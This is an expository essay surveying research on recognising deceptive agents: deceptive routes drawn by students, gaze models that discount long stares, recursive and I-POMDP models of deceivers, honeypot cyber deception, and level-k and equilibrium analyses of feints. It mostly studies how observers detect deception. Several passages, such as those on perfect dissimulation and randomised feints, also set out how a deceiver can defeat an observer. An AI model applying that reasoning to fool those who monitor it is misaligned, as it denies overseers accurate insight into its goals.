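People who are trying to hide a destination sometimes take very strange routes. In *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*, Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson gave 25 graduate students drawings of a starting point, a target and two decoys. They asked each student for the route they would normally take and one that would not give away the target. The normal routes were mostly straight lines. Between 72 and 80 per cent of the deceptive routes, depending on the layout, began by moving away from the target, and more than half included a U-turn. One student described the method as "doodling lines all over the place".

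A recogniser with a rationality measure would have little trouble with doodles. But lengthening a pencil line takes almost no effort, and the instructions for the deceptive routes ended with "Be creative." Jian and colleagues call some of the behaviour "blatantly suspicious" and suggest that students may have imagined a surveillance system that watched only occasionally. In a follow-up, *Towards deceptive intention* (2006), Jian, Matsuka and colleagues asked 33 people to avoid suspicious movements as well as deceive. Most participants thought that not looking suspicious mattered more than deceiving, but the researchers report that the drawings still revealed deceptive intention.

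Honest people take odd routes too, so a recogniser that treats every detour as a warning will raise many false alarms. It can raise fewer if it learns how agents usually travel to each goal. Elhadad and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that kept turning round on the spot before it moved. With six candidate goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, a recogniser that had learned from such journeys scored 0.84 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, while one that had learned optimal behaviour scored 0.57. This kind of learning helps a recogniser treat an agent's odd habits as normal, but it doesn't help with a deceiver who takes a normal route.

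### Evidence from the eyes

If a deceiver can make the path look normal, an observer might do better with evidence that is harder to control. Gaze may be such evidence, because people usually look at things they plan to use. In *Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games*, Newn, Velloso and colleagues showed spectators where players of an online board game were looking. They compared nine ways of displaying the gaze, and spectators could infer the players' intentions accurately with all nine.

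Singh and colleagues (2018) had already built gaze into a goal recogniser. Their model scores each goal by how often and how long a person looks at it, and combines that score with evidence from physical actions. It assumes that the person isn't using their gaze to mislead. Le and colleagues adapted it for people who look at the wrong place on purpose.

Their first addition is the honesty degree:

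h(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 · (d − 350)))

Here d is the time in milliseconds that the person has spent looking at a goal. The honesty degree falls as the look gets longer, from 0.92 after 300 milliseconds to 0.5 after 350 and 0.08 after 400. The theory is that deceivers stare at bogus goals. Le and colleagues cite a penalty-kick study by Wood and colleagues (2017), in which players looked longer at the side where they did not shoot.

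The threshold is a bit odd because Le and colleagues base it on the length of a single fixation (a period when the eye rests on one spot, about 300 milliseconds on average) but define d as the total time over all fixations on the goal. Taken literally, the formula drops to about four in a million after two ordinary fixations, so almost any sustained interest would count as deceptive.

The second addition, which they call visual acuity, allows for people who watch their real goal out of the corner of an eye. When someone stares suspiciously at one target, the model credits part of that stare to the other goals. The share is (1 − h) · f(θ), where h is the honesty degree of the stare and

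f(θ) = exp(−(θ − 1.4)²)

θ is the angle, in radians, between the point of gaze and the other goal. Le and colleagues take 1.4 radians, about 80 degrees, as the limit of peripheral vision. Up to that limit, a goal gets more weight the farther it is from the point of gaze. Visual acuity is sharpest at the point of gaze, but Le and colleagues reverse this pattern because they expect a deceiver to look away from the real goal.

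The full model multiplies three quantities for each goal and scales the results to add up to 1:

P(g | actions, gaze) = κ · exp(−Δ(g, O)) · h(g) · G(g)

The first is the likelihood from the physical actions with β = 1, the second is the honesty degree, and G(g) is the goal's share of the adjusted looking times and counts. κ is a scaling constant.

Suppose a player on the two-goal grid has taken the middle column to (5,10), where her actions favour neither goal. She has looked at A for 400 milliseconds and at B for 300. If we use only looking times and leave out the visual acuity adjustment, the model gives B a probability of 0.90. This is right if she wants B and has been staring at A as a decoy, but the model would wrongly give the same result for an honest player who wants A and has looked at it for longer.

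### Two studies with human deceivers

Le and colleagues first tested the model with 30 people who steered a vehicle through grid maps with three to six candidate goals. Each person played ten maps in each of three rounds. In the first round they simply went to the goal. In the second they tried to deceive an imaginary observer with their path, without knowing that anyone would use their gaze to infer the goal. In the third they knew this and tried to deceive with both path and gaze. Everyone played the rounds in this order, so practice may explain some of the differences between rounds.

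The second study used recordings of 40 people playing Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim train routes between cities and can block each other. Newn, Allison and colleagues (2018) had collected the data for *Looks can be deceiving*. Some players did not know that their opponent could see their gaze, while others knew this and manipulated their gaze.

The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the real goal or, in Ticket to Ride, to routes that the player claimed.

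| Model | Map: honest path and gaze | Map: deceptive path, natural gaze | Map: deceptive path and gaze | Ticket to Ride: natural gaze | Ticket to Ride: deceptive gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Actions with rationality measure | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Gaze only, assumed honest | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Actions and gaze, assumed honest | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
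| Actions and gaze, adjusted for deception | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The rationality measure did not help against these deceivers. It slightly lowered the average probability of the real goal in all three rounds on the maps, and made no difference in Ticket to Ride. Adding it to the adjusted gaze model did not help either. Le and colleagues explain that the measure flattens the probabilities but cannot raise that of the real goal. This is slightly overstated, since flattening does raise the real goal's probability while a bogus goal is rated most likely, as at (4,10) on the grid. But flattening lowers that probability once the real goal is rated most likely, and in these tests the losses outweighed the gains.

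The results for gaze depend on the task. On the maps, gaze was useful when people disguised only their path: the model that used honest gaze alone scored 0.42 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.32 for actions alone. Once people disguised their gaze as well, trusting it was less accurate than ignoring it. Adjusting for deception recovered the lost accuracy, but was no more accurate than ignoring gaze. The adjusted model settled on the right goal earlier than the actions-only model in the first two rounds, but in the third the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

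In Ticket to Ride the adjusted model did much better. On the combined measure it scored 0.74 with natural gaze and 0.95 with deceptive gaze, while the model that trusted gaze scored 0.46 and 0.31. So the players' attempts to mislead seem to have made them easier to read, at least for a model built to discount long stares. Part of this success may come just from ignoring objects that were never goals, because the wrong answers included things like the player's own cards and the opponent's profile as well as other routes.

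Le and colleagues think the two games differ because of memory. A player can easily remember one red square on a small grid and then look elsewhere. Remembering several routes across a map of North America is much harder, so the player has to keep looking back at them. Keeping a normal gaze would make the second game harder to play, which is why the player's eye movements are informative there.

### When looking normal is cheap

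An experiment in *Strategic Gaze* (Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldlücke, 2018) fits this explanation. One player chose one of four boxes on a screen, and another tried to guess which. The hider earned money if the guess was wrong, and the seeker earned money if it was right. Seekers who could not see the hider's gaze guessed correctly 29 per cent of the time. This rose to 51 per cent when they saw recordings of hiders who had not expected anyone to see their gaze. When hiders knew that the seeker was watching their gaze live, the rate fell back to 29 per cent, or 25 per cent if the computer had assigned the hider's box at random.

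Most hiders managed this by looking at all four boxes, often many times. This took little effort, since the task was only to press one of four keys. Hausfeld and Fischbacher found something similar when observers judged from gaze alone how much people cared about others' welfare. The observers succeeded only when the people they watched had nothing to gain from appearing generous.

An odd path or a long stare is therefore evidence of deception only where a deceiver can't easily avoid it. Even then, the observer has to know whether it points towards the real goal or away from it. In the version of the box game with assigned boxes, there were 36 rounds in which the hider looked at only one box. That was the assigned box in 16 of them, or 44 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, so a rule that counted long stares against a goal would have made the seeker worse off. One participant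 reported looking at the chosen box because the other player would not expect it. Whether a stare is a decoy or a double bluff depends on how the deceiver expects the observer to interpret it, and neither the rationality measure nor the honesty degree represents that expectation.

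## What must a recogniser contain if it is to expect deception?

To allow for a bluff, an observer needs a model of an agent that is thinking about her. A naive recogniser considers one kind of agent for each goal, and that agent simply wants to get there. A deception-aware recogniser considers at least two kinds for each goal, one honest and one deceptive. It calculates how likely each would be to do what the observer has seen, and averages the results:

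P(g | o) ∝ P(g) · [(1 − δ) · P(o | g, honest) + δ · P(o | g, deceptive)]

Here o is the observed behaviour, and ∝ means "proportional to". The new number, δ (delta), is the probability, before any observation, that the agent is trying to mislead the observer. If δ is 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary recogniser's.

The observer already has a model of the honest agent, but she has to normalise its likelihood, because exp(−β · Δ) gives only relative weights. The missing constant is the same for every goal, so it cancels when all agents follow this formula, but not when some follow a different one.

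The deceptive likelihood is harder to find. She could estimate it from good records of past deceivers. Without them, she has to work out what a deceiver would do, which requires knowing whether it wants her to believe its goal is A or just to be unsure, and how many extra steps it is willing to take. She also needs to know how the deceiver expects her to interpret its path. A deceiver that expects her to believe a feint will move towards A first, but one that expects her to recognise the feint may just walk straight to B.

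### The feint on the grid

We can reduce the observation on the two-goal grid to whether the agent is left or right of the middle column after 13 steps. Suppose honest agents are on the side of their own goal with a probability of 0.9975, so that an observer with δ = 0 reaches the same conclusion as before. Suppose deceivers are always on the other side. If a fifth of all agents are deceivers, whatever their goal, then

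P(left | A) = 0.8 × 0.9975 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.798

P(left | B) = 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.202

With equal priors, an agent on the left wants A with a probability of about 0.80, instead of 0.9975. The observer now knows how often to expect feints, but at this point she can't tell agents that feint from honest ones. Her best guess is still A, so she will still be wrong about every agent that feints.

If she has to guard one goal immediately, and both mistakes are equally bad, the lower confidence doesn't change her decision. It can change her decision if one mistake is much worse than the other, or if she has a safe third option. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) uses a standard puzzle with such an option, the tiger game. One of two doors hides a prize, and the other hides a tiger. A contestant can open a door, which scores 10 for the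 prize or −100 for the tiger, or listen for a growl, which scores −1. If q is the probability that the prize is behind a given door, opening that door has an expected score of 10q − 100(1 − q). With one move left, opening it is better than listening only if q is above 0.9.

The guard now has the same payoffs: 10 for guarding the right goal, −100 for guarding the wrong one and −1 for waiting. The table shows her best choice when she sees the agent on the left.

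| Share of agents that feint (δ) | Probability of A | If she must choose now | If she may wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9975 | Guard A | Guard A |
| 0.05 | 0.948 | Guard A | Guard A |
| 0.1 | 0.898 | Guard A | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.798 | Guard A | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.499 | Toss-up | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | Guard B | Wait |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | Guard B | Guard B |

One deceiver in ten is enough to make her wait. If nearly all agents feint, she can act again, because a step to the left is then good evidence for B.

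Waiting has a further benefit on the grid, because an agent that feints has to turn round. Suppose the observer knows that deceivers turn back at (2,10), while an honest agent there steps away from its goal with a probability of about 0.12, which is roughly what the exponential rule gives for a step that adds 2 to the cost. With δ at 0.2, one step back to (3,10) raises the probability of B to 0.68. The naive observer gives B only 0.018 there and doesn't favour it until (6,10), three steps later. This gain depends on knowing where deceivers turn, which a deceiver has good reason to vary.

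### Deriving the deceiver's behaviour

The calculation above assumed that deceivers always feint. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead derive deceptive behaviour from a deceiver's costs and its model of the observer. In their setting, one of two flatmates has walked to the kitchen, taken a snack from the fridge and dropped a crumb on the way back. A detective sees the crumb, but not the path, and has to infer who took the snack. The thief's identity corresponds to the goal on the grid.

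Their recursive simulation model begins with the cost of a path p to a suspect s who reasons at level k:

C(sₖ, p) = w · len(p) + (1 − w) · accusation(sₖ₋₁)

The term len(p) is the length of the path, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The accusation term is the probability that a detective one level down would accuse the suspect if they took this path, rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The weight w sets how much the suspect cares about a short walk compared with avoiding accusation.

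A softmax function then turns costs into probabilities by giving each path a weight of exp(−C/τ). Like α in the model of Savas and colleagues, a larger τ makes the suspect's choice more random.

The detective doesn't see the path, so the model next works out where the crumb might be. The crumb is equally likely to fall at any point on the way back, so each path that passes through a place e contributes its own probability divided by its length:

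P(e | sₖ) ∝ Σ exp(−C(sₖ, p) / τ) / len(p), summed over the paths that include e

(The paper's equation puts the cost at level k − 1, but the description of the suspects and detectives requires level k.) Teo and colleagues approximate this sum by sampling 1,000 paths for each suspect that never cross the same tile twice.

Finally, Bayes' rule turns the evidence into an accusation:

accusation(sₖ) = P(sₖ | e) ∝ P(e | sₖ) · P(sₖ)

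The recursion starts with a level-0 detective who accuses both suspects equally, whatever the evidence. The model builds four roles on this detective.

| Role | Level | Assumption about the other side | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive suspect | 1 | The detective ignores the evidence | Takes a short path |
| Naive detective | 1 | Suspects take short paths | Accuses the suspect whose short paths best fit the crumb |
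| Sophisticated suspect | 2 | The detective is naive | May take a longer way back so that the crumb points to the other suspect |
| Sophisticated detective | 2 | Suspects are sophisticated | Allows for a crumb that somebody left to mislead |

The naive suspect cannot influence the level-0 detective, so the accusation term in its cost function is constant and only path length matters. The sophisticated suspect has the same cost function but acts deceptively because it can influence the naive detective.

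It can also supply the deceptive likelihood on the grid. An agent bound for B can take the middle column, which puts it at (8,10) after 13 steps, or it can feint through (2,10). The direct path has a rescaled length of 0 and the feint a rescaled length of 1. The accusation is the naive observer's probability for B after 13 steps, minus a half. With w = 0.4, the direct path has a penalty of 0.30 and the feint 0.10, so with τ = 0.2 the agent feints with a probability of 0.73. Raising w to 0.7 gives path length more weight. The penalties become 0.15 and 0.55, and the agent feints with a probability of only 0.12.

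Suppose an observer is certain that she is watching a deceiver of this kind, and sees it on the left. She should give A a probability of 0.27 if w is 0.4, but 0.88 if w is 0.7. She therefore can't tell which way to read an agent's path just from knowing that it would like to deceive her. She also has to know how much it will give up to do so.

The sophisticated detective treats every suspect as sophisticated, which amounts to setting δ to 1. This suited Teo and colleagues' experiments, in which participants knew what kind of suspect they faced. An observer who doesn't know has to average the two likelihoods. With δ = 0.2 and w = 0.4, the probability that an agent on the left wants A is 0.85. This is higher than the 0.80 we found earlier because these deceivers sometimes go straight to their goal.

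### Several models of the same agent

Researchers on cooperating robots were already averaging over possible versions of another agent in the 1990s. *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995) describes an agent choosing an action whose result depends on what others do. In the paper's recursive modelling method, the agent represents its own decision as a table of payoffs. Below that table, it keeps several alternative models of every other agent, each with a probability of being correct. A model of a rational agent contains that agent's own table of payoffs and its models of others, and the nesting continues in the same way.

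The nesting stops where the agent runs out of information. There it uses a no-information model, which gives every action the same probability, much as the level-0 detective is equally likely to accuse either suspect. The method also allows for the possibility that the other agent doesn't reason at all.

In their example, two robots gather information from two observation points, worth 2 and 4. Both robots benefit from anything either one learns, but each robot's travel reduces only its own reward. The first robot is nearer the point worth 2, and the second is nearer the point worth 4. Trees stand between the second robot and the point worth 4, and the first robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the second being able to see through them.

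The first robot solves the nested models from the bottom up. It has no reason to think that the second robot can predict its actions, so at the bottom level it gives each of its own actions equal probability. The second robot's best choice is then to go to the better point if it can see it, and to stay put if it can't. The first robot therefore expects it to go to the better point with a probability of 0.1 and to stay put with a probability of 0.9. The first robot's own expected payoffs are then 1.4 for the poorer point, 2 for the better one and 0.4 for staying where it is, so it goes to the better point. It would choose differently if the probability that the second robot can see through the trees were above 0.25.

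That probability plays the same role as δ. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, call the procedure Bayesian model averaging. Neither robot is deceiving the other here, but the method can easily include a deceiver as one more model, with its own payoffs and beliefs about the observer. An observer could also include several deceivers who differ in how long a detour they will accept.

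### Beliefs that change along the way

The recursive modelling method handles a single decision, but a recogniser has to follow an agent whose beliefs may change over time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended the idea to sequences of actions. They started from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that has to act without knowing the exact state of the world. The agent keeps a probability for every possible state and updates these probabilities after each action and observation. In their interactive version, the I-POMDP, each state combines the physical state s with a model m of the other agent, which can include that agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities.

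After each step, agent i updates its belief b about both parts. Leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the update is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(aⱼ | m) · T(s, a, s′) · Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) · Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) · U(m, aⱼ, oⱼ, m′)

The sum runs over the earlier states and models, and over everything the other agent, j, might have done (aⱼ) or seen (oⱼ). For an observer watching an agent on the grid, P(aⱼ | m) is the probability that an agent of type m takes a given step. T is the probability that the two sides' actions, written together as a, lead to the new position, and Oᵢ is the probability of what the observer then sees. Oⱼ is the probability of what the agent sees, and U is 1 if seeing it would turn an agent of type m into one of type m′, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary recogniser does not need Oⱼ or U.

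These last terms matter if the agent can watch the observer. Suppose the observer sends a guard to A in plain view. A deceiver bound for B learns that its feint has worked and may turn round at once, while an honest agent bound for A keeps going. An observer who tracks what the agent has learned can anticipate the turn.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly observe or alter another's model. A deceiver can therefore change the observer's beliefs only by doing something the observer can detect. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that an agent modelled as rational chooses with equal probability among its best actions and never takes any other. A single careless step then rules out a model, as in Ramírez and Geffner's first recogniser. Teo and colleagues avoid this by using a softmax, which gives every action some probability.

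Here too, the nesting has to end somewhere. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent can also have beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. If an agent's goal counts as part of its preferences, a naive observer is at level 1, since she infers the goals of agents that ignore her. A deceiver who models her is at level 2, and an observer who expects that deceiver is at level 3. Teo and colleagues number the levels differently and would put the observer who expects deception at level 2.

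Each extra level multiplies the computation. With M models at each level, solving an I-POMDP with l levels requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. If M is five, that is roughly 5 POMDPs for one level, 25 for two and 125 for three. Finding the best plan for even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, and no algorithm can solve every case when it is unlimited.

Treating the other agent as noise takes much less computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show what this loses in a version of the tiger game where another agent may open a door and so move the tiger. Two growls from the same side are then weaker evidence, because the tiger may have moved between them. The player also can't learn the other agent's habits, because the noise level is fixed. Lowering β has the same drawback for a recogniser.

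Another way to work out what a deceiver would do is to use game theory to find an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, compute one for an attacker with a private goal and a defender who allocates resources according to what she infers. The attacker randomly mixes shortest paths with longer ones, and the equilibrium gives the probability of each kind. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid equilibria because a game may have several, with no clear way to choose between them, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if the other side departs from it. Their approach avoids both problems, but the observer has to supply the list of models and their probabilities.

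### An application in cyber defence

Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, used an I-POMDP to find out what an intruder in a honeypot wants. A honeypot is a computer that exists only to attract attackers. The intruder may want to steal private data, tamper with data that a business depends on, or gain permanent access with full privileges. The defender can plant fake files, add vulnerabilities and mislead the intruder about its privileges.

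Eleven variables describe the situation, and their values can combine in 4,608 ways. Shinde and colleagues make this manageable with a factored I-POMDP, which stores the probabilities as compact decision diagrams over the variables instead of listing every combination. A program found the defender's strategy in about six minutes.

In this case the defender does the deceiving. The three kinds of intruder look much alike at first, because they all search the machine and the system logs are too noisy to tell one search from another. They react differently to a decoy, and the defender knows for certain when an intruder touches one, so a well-placed decoy provides a much clearer observation than the logs do.

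Shinde and colleagues ran 30 simulated trials for each strategy. Intruders stayed for an average of 5.90 steps with the adaptive defender, 4.30 with a defender that only watched, and 3.26 on a machine with every decoy in place from the start. Intruders often left that machine after finding data of a kind they didn't expect. The adaptive defender often identified the type of intruder with near certainty within six steps. It did better than the other two both in simulation and on a real machine, though noisier observations on the real machine kept it from reaching full certainty.

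When Shinde and colleagues had intruders assign a probability of 0.1 to the presence of decoys, the intruders often left quickly, even though they had little reason to suspect a trap. For an intruder interpreting what it finds, this probability is a δ, and it was enough to change the intruder's decision, as it was for the guard on the grid.

The study provides limited evidence about recognising deceivers. The defender reasons at level 1 about intruders at level 0, and no intruder pretends to want something else. The simulated intruders also followed the policies in the defender's model. The study does show that a defender can solve a problem of this size when the nesting is shallow.

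### When agents with different goals behave alike

More levels, better estimates of δ and more computing time all help an observer only if agents with different goals behave differently. Let c be the total probability of the observed behaviour for an agent that wants A, counting both honest and deceptive agents, and suppose it is the same for an agent that wants B. Then

P(A | o) = P(A) · c / (P(A) · c + P(B) · c) = P(A)

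The posterior equals the prior, whatever the value of δ and however sophisticated the model behind c.

Shinde and Doshi (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, give an example with two types of defender. An active defender protects critical machines but leaves honeypots alone, while a passive defender never intervenes. Neither type intervenes on a honeypot, so a rational attacker there who began with equal probabilities for the two types keeps them after seeing the defender do nothing. An attacker who doesn't know that honeypots exist takes the inaction as a sign that the defender is passive. If active defenders intervene on half of all machines, this attacker raises the probability of the passive type from one half to two thirds. An attacker with a poor model of the situation can therefore end up worse off than one with no evidence.

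This separates simulation from dissimulation. An observer can see through simulation when the agent's behaviour depends on its goal. If deceivers always lean away from their goal, she can learn to infer that the goal is on the opposite side. A deceiver can weaken this dependence by feinting only some of the time. If exactly half of the agents bound for each goal lean left, she learns nothing from the lean, even though every agent that leans away from its goal is simulating. In perfect dissimulation, the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its goal at all, so there is no pattern for her to learn.

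Lewis and Miller (2023) argue for ambiguity in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*. They write that actions that move equally towards two goals make those goals indistinguishable "regardless of one's recognition system". They also cite Liu and colleagues (2021) for evidence that ambiguous behaviour deceives human observers who are not naive.

However, a path can be equally efficient for two goals without being equally *common* among the agents that have them. Suppose only B is worth hiding. A fifth of the agents bound for B deliberately walk up the middle column to (5,10), while all other agents choose at random from the 3,003 shortest paths to their goal. Only one of those paths goes all the way up the middle column before turning. An agent that takes the middle column then wants B with a probability of 0.998, although the cost-based recogniser still gives 0.5. If half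 of the other agents also walk straight up because they dislike turning, the probability falls to 0.55. A deceiver is safe from every recogniser only if agents with other goals are just as likely to take the same path, which the deceiver can't ensure by itself.

Even perfect dissimulation ends at the last deceptive point, and Lewis and Miller's agents were well short of perfect. They learned by trial and error to choose, from the actions that made enough progress, those that left a simulated observer most uncertain. The probability of the real goal still rose as the agents approached it, though on average it stayed lower than for an honest agent. Lewis and Miller assumed a naive observer, so their results don't show how well ambiguity works against an observer that expects it.

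In another test, a computer-controlled pirate headed for whichever goal it rated most likely and tried to catch the agent at its real goal. On maps with discrete steps, it caught the honest agent in 64.5 per cent of trials and the ambiguous one in 54.0 per cent. Lewis and Miller had expected a larger difference. Some of the agent's detours only made its own journey longer. They either made the pirate less sure of the real goal without changing its course, or sent it towards a false goal that was on the pirate's way to the real one.

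## How many levels of reasoning are enough?

A deceiver that expects the observer to see through a feint can go straight to its goal, so each side has a reason to think one step further than the other. The recogniser's designer has to decide how many of these steps to include.

Economists describe levels of reasoning with a scheme called level-k reasoning. It starts with a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about anyone else, and builds each higher level as a response to a lower one. The lecture notes *Minicourse on “Level-k Thinking”* list versions by Nagel (1995) and by Stahl and Wilson (1995), which describe how experimental subjects first respond to a game.

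### Up the levels on the grid

Suppose the agent on the two-goal grid can either go straight to its goal or make the six-step feint. After 13 steps, it is on its own goal's side if it went straight, and on the other side if it feinted. The observer sees its position at that point and has to guess its goal. She can trust what she sees and guess the nearer goal, or assume a feint and guess the farther one.

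We number the levels as Teo and colleagues do, so that an agent responds to an observer one level below it and an observer expects an agent at her own level. On the grid, their level-1 agent goes straight and their level-1 observer trusts, while the level-2 agent feints and the level-2 observer inverts. A level-3 agent goes straight again, because that misleads an observer who inverts, and a level-3 observer trusts again.

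| | Level-1 agent (straight) | Level-2 agent (feints) | Level-3 agent (straight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 observer (trusts) | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Level-2 observer (inverts) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Level-3 observer (trusts) | Right | Wrong | Right |

The level-3 observer can follow everything a level-2 agent is thinking, but the agent still fools her because she expects something cleverer. She makes the same guess as the naive observer, for a more complicated reason. The level-2 observer is wrong about every honest agent. Deeper reasoning is therefore not better in itself, because the observer's level has to match the agent's, or at least lead to the same guess as the matching level would.

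*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush along the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick, takes the Huarong Road, and Kongming catches him. In the table's terms, Cao Cao is a level-2 observer facing a level-3 deceiver.

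Crawford's other military example is D-Day. In 1944 the Allies put a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, and then landed in Normandy. The Germans may have believed the message, but Crawford allows that they may have expected a double bluff and inverted the message one time too many. Level-1 and level-3 observers make the same mistake, so we can't infer from the mistake alone how deeply the Germans were reasoning.

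### Assuming a mix of levels

A level-k player is certain of the other side's level, which is a strange thing to be certain of. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replace this certainty with a distribution. In their cognitive hierarchy, players at step 0 choose at random. Players at step k choose the best response to a population spread over steps 0 to k − 1, so each player believes that nobody else reasons as far. The model needs one number, the average number of steps λ, and gives the share of players at step k by the Poisson formula:

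f(k) = exp(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

Camerer and colleagues report that an average of 1.5 levels of reasoning (λ = 1.5) fits the data from many games, and *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a later study, also supports a Poisson distribution of levels. With that average, about 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent at higher levels.

To apply this to the grid, suppose fooling the observer is worth 20 steps to the agent. A feint adds 6 steps, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of fooling her by more than 0.3. We keep the earlier numbering, in which an observer's model of the agents includes those at her own level. Level-0 agents choose a route at random, so their position gives no information about their goal.

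A level-2 agent believes that 40 per cent of observers guess at random and 60 per cent trust. It feints because feinting raises its chance of success by 0.6. The level-2 observer expects 33 level-1 agents, who go straight, for every 25 level-2 agents, who feint. She therefore trusts, whereas the level-2 observer in the table inverted. The level-3 observer also counts 13 level-3 agents, who feint too. She expects 38 agents to feint and 33 to go straight, so she inverts, whereas the level-3 observer in the table trusted. The choices then stop alternating, and every agent from level 2 up feints while every observer from level 3 up inverts.

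In this population, an observer who inverts is right 55 per cent of the time and one who trusts is right 45 per cent of the time. If the average number of steps is 1 instead of 1.5, the two figures swap, and no observer at any level inverts. The better policy changes at an average of about 1.26 steps. An observer who assumes a distribution doesn't rely on a single level, but she still has to estimate how deeply agents reason on average. A fairly small error in that estimate can lead her to the wrong policy. The figure of 1.5 comes from laboratory games, and people trying to hide a destination may well reason more or less than that.

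### Solving the game without levels

Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium instead, so that nobody has to guess how many levels deep anyone reasons. Here are the agent's payoffs when fooling the observer adds 20 and a feint subtracts 6.

| | Observer trusts | Observer inverts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes straight | 0 | 20 |
| Agent feints | 14 | −6 |

The observer wants to guess correctly, and she initially considers the two goals equally likely. Suppose first that every agent is strategic, meaning that it chooses whichever route benefits it more. If she always trusts, the agents should feint. If they always feint, she should invert. But if she always inverts, they should go straight, and then she should trust again. This is the same cycle as in the table of levels, so no equilibrium exists in which both sides behave predictably.

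Both sides must therefore randomise, and each will do so only if its two options are equally good. Let q be the probability that the observer inverts. An agent that goes straight gets 20q on average, and one that feints gets 20(1 − q) − 6. Setting these equal gives

q = (20 − 6) / 40 = 0.35

The observer is right to trust when the agent has gone straight and to invert when it has feinted. The two options are equally good only if agents feint exactly half the time, in which case either one gives her the right answer half the time.

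So she does no better than an observer who can't see the agent. But the agent is still worse off for being in view. It gets 20 × 0.35 = 7 on average, while an agent that nobody could see would walk straight to its goal and get 10. The difference of 3 comes from taking six extra steps half the time.

If a feint takes 16 extra steps instead of 6, the observer inverts with a probability of only 0.1, and the agent's average payoff falls to 2. But agents still feint half the time, because that rate depends on what keeps the observer undecided, not on how many extra steps a feint takes. Her accuracy stays at one half until a feint takes 20 extra steps. Above that, feinting is never worthwhile, and she can trust every agent.

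### When some agents are honest

Now suppose that only a share s of the agents are strategic and the rest always go straight. If all the strategic agents feint, an observer who trusts is right with probability 1 − s, and one who inverts is right with probability s. She should therefore trust as long as s is below one half. If she trusts, a strategic agent gets 14 by feinting and 0 by going straight, so it feints. Neither side gains by changing, and the observer is right as often as agents are honest, which is 80 per cent of the time when a fifth of them are strategic.

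If s is above one half, this arrangement fails because the observer would do better to invert. The strategic agents then have to feint less often, so that feints make up half of all journeys, and each feints with probability 1/(2s). If 80 per cent of agents are strategic, for example, each of these feints with probability 0.625. The observer again inverts with probability 0.35 and is right half the time, so honest agents make her more accurate only when they are in the majority.

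*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) had found a similar division in a game in which one side sends the other a message about what it intends to do. Crawford wanted to explain why deceptions like the fake army in the Thames often work, when in ordinary equilibrium they would fail. Suppose that two enemies have opposed interests and that the message itself does not affect their payoffs. If the message were informative, the receiver could use it to do better, which would make the sender worse off. The sender would then prefer an uninformative message, so in equilibrium the receiver ignores it.

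Crawford's solution was to mix rational players with players of limited rationality, some of whom tell the truth or believe what they hear. In some cases the rational players follow a predictable strategy and exploit the others without being fooled themselves, while in others they have to randomise. Which case applies depends partly on the mix of players. Rational players can get more than they would in ordinary equilibrium if there are enough less rational players, but nobody can if there are too few.

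The grid differs in that a feint has a downside for the deceiver and the observer is always rational, but there too, honest agents give the observer a reason to believe what she sees.

### Observers who know only averages

In Crawford's model, the rational players know how the other side behaves. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) drops that assumption. Its players know how others behave on average across a group of situations, but not in each one. The averages are correct, but the players mistakenly apply them to every situation in the group. The paper connects this mistake to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underrate how much behaviour depends on the situation.

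An earlier version of the paper, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), *Towards a Theory of Deception*, illustrates the idea with a Grimm fairy tale. A goat tells her seven kids that they will know the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. The kids turn him away twice, each time telling him how they recognised him. On his third visit he has a soft voice and white feet, and they open the door. White feet are normally good evidence that a visitor is not the wolf, but they are worthless as evidence once the wolf knows that the kids check for them.

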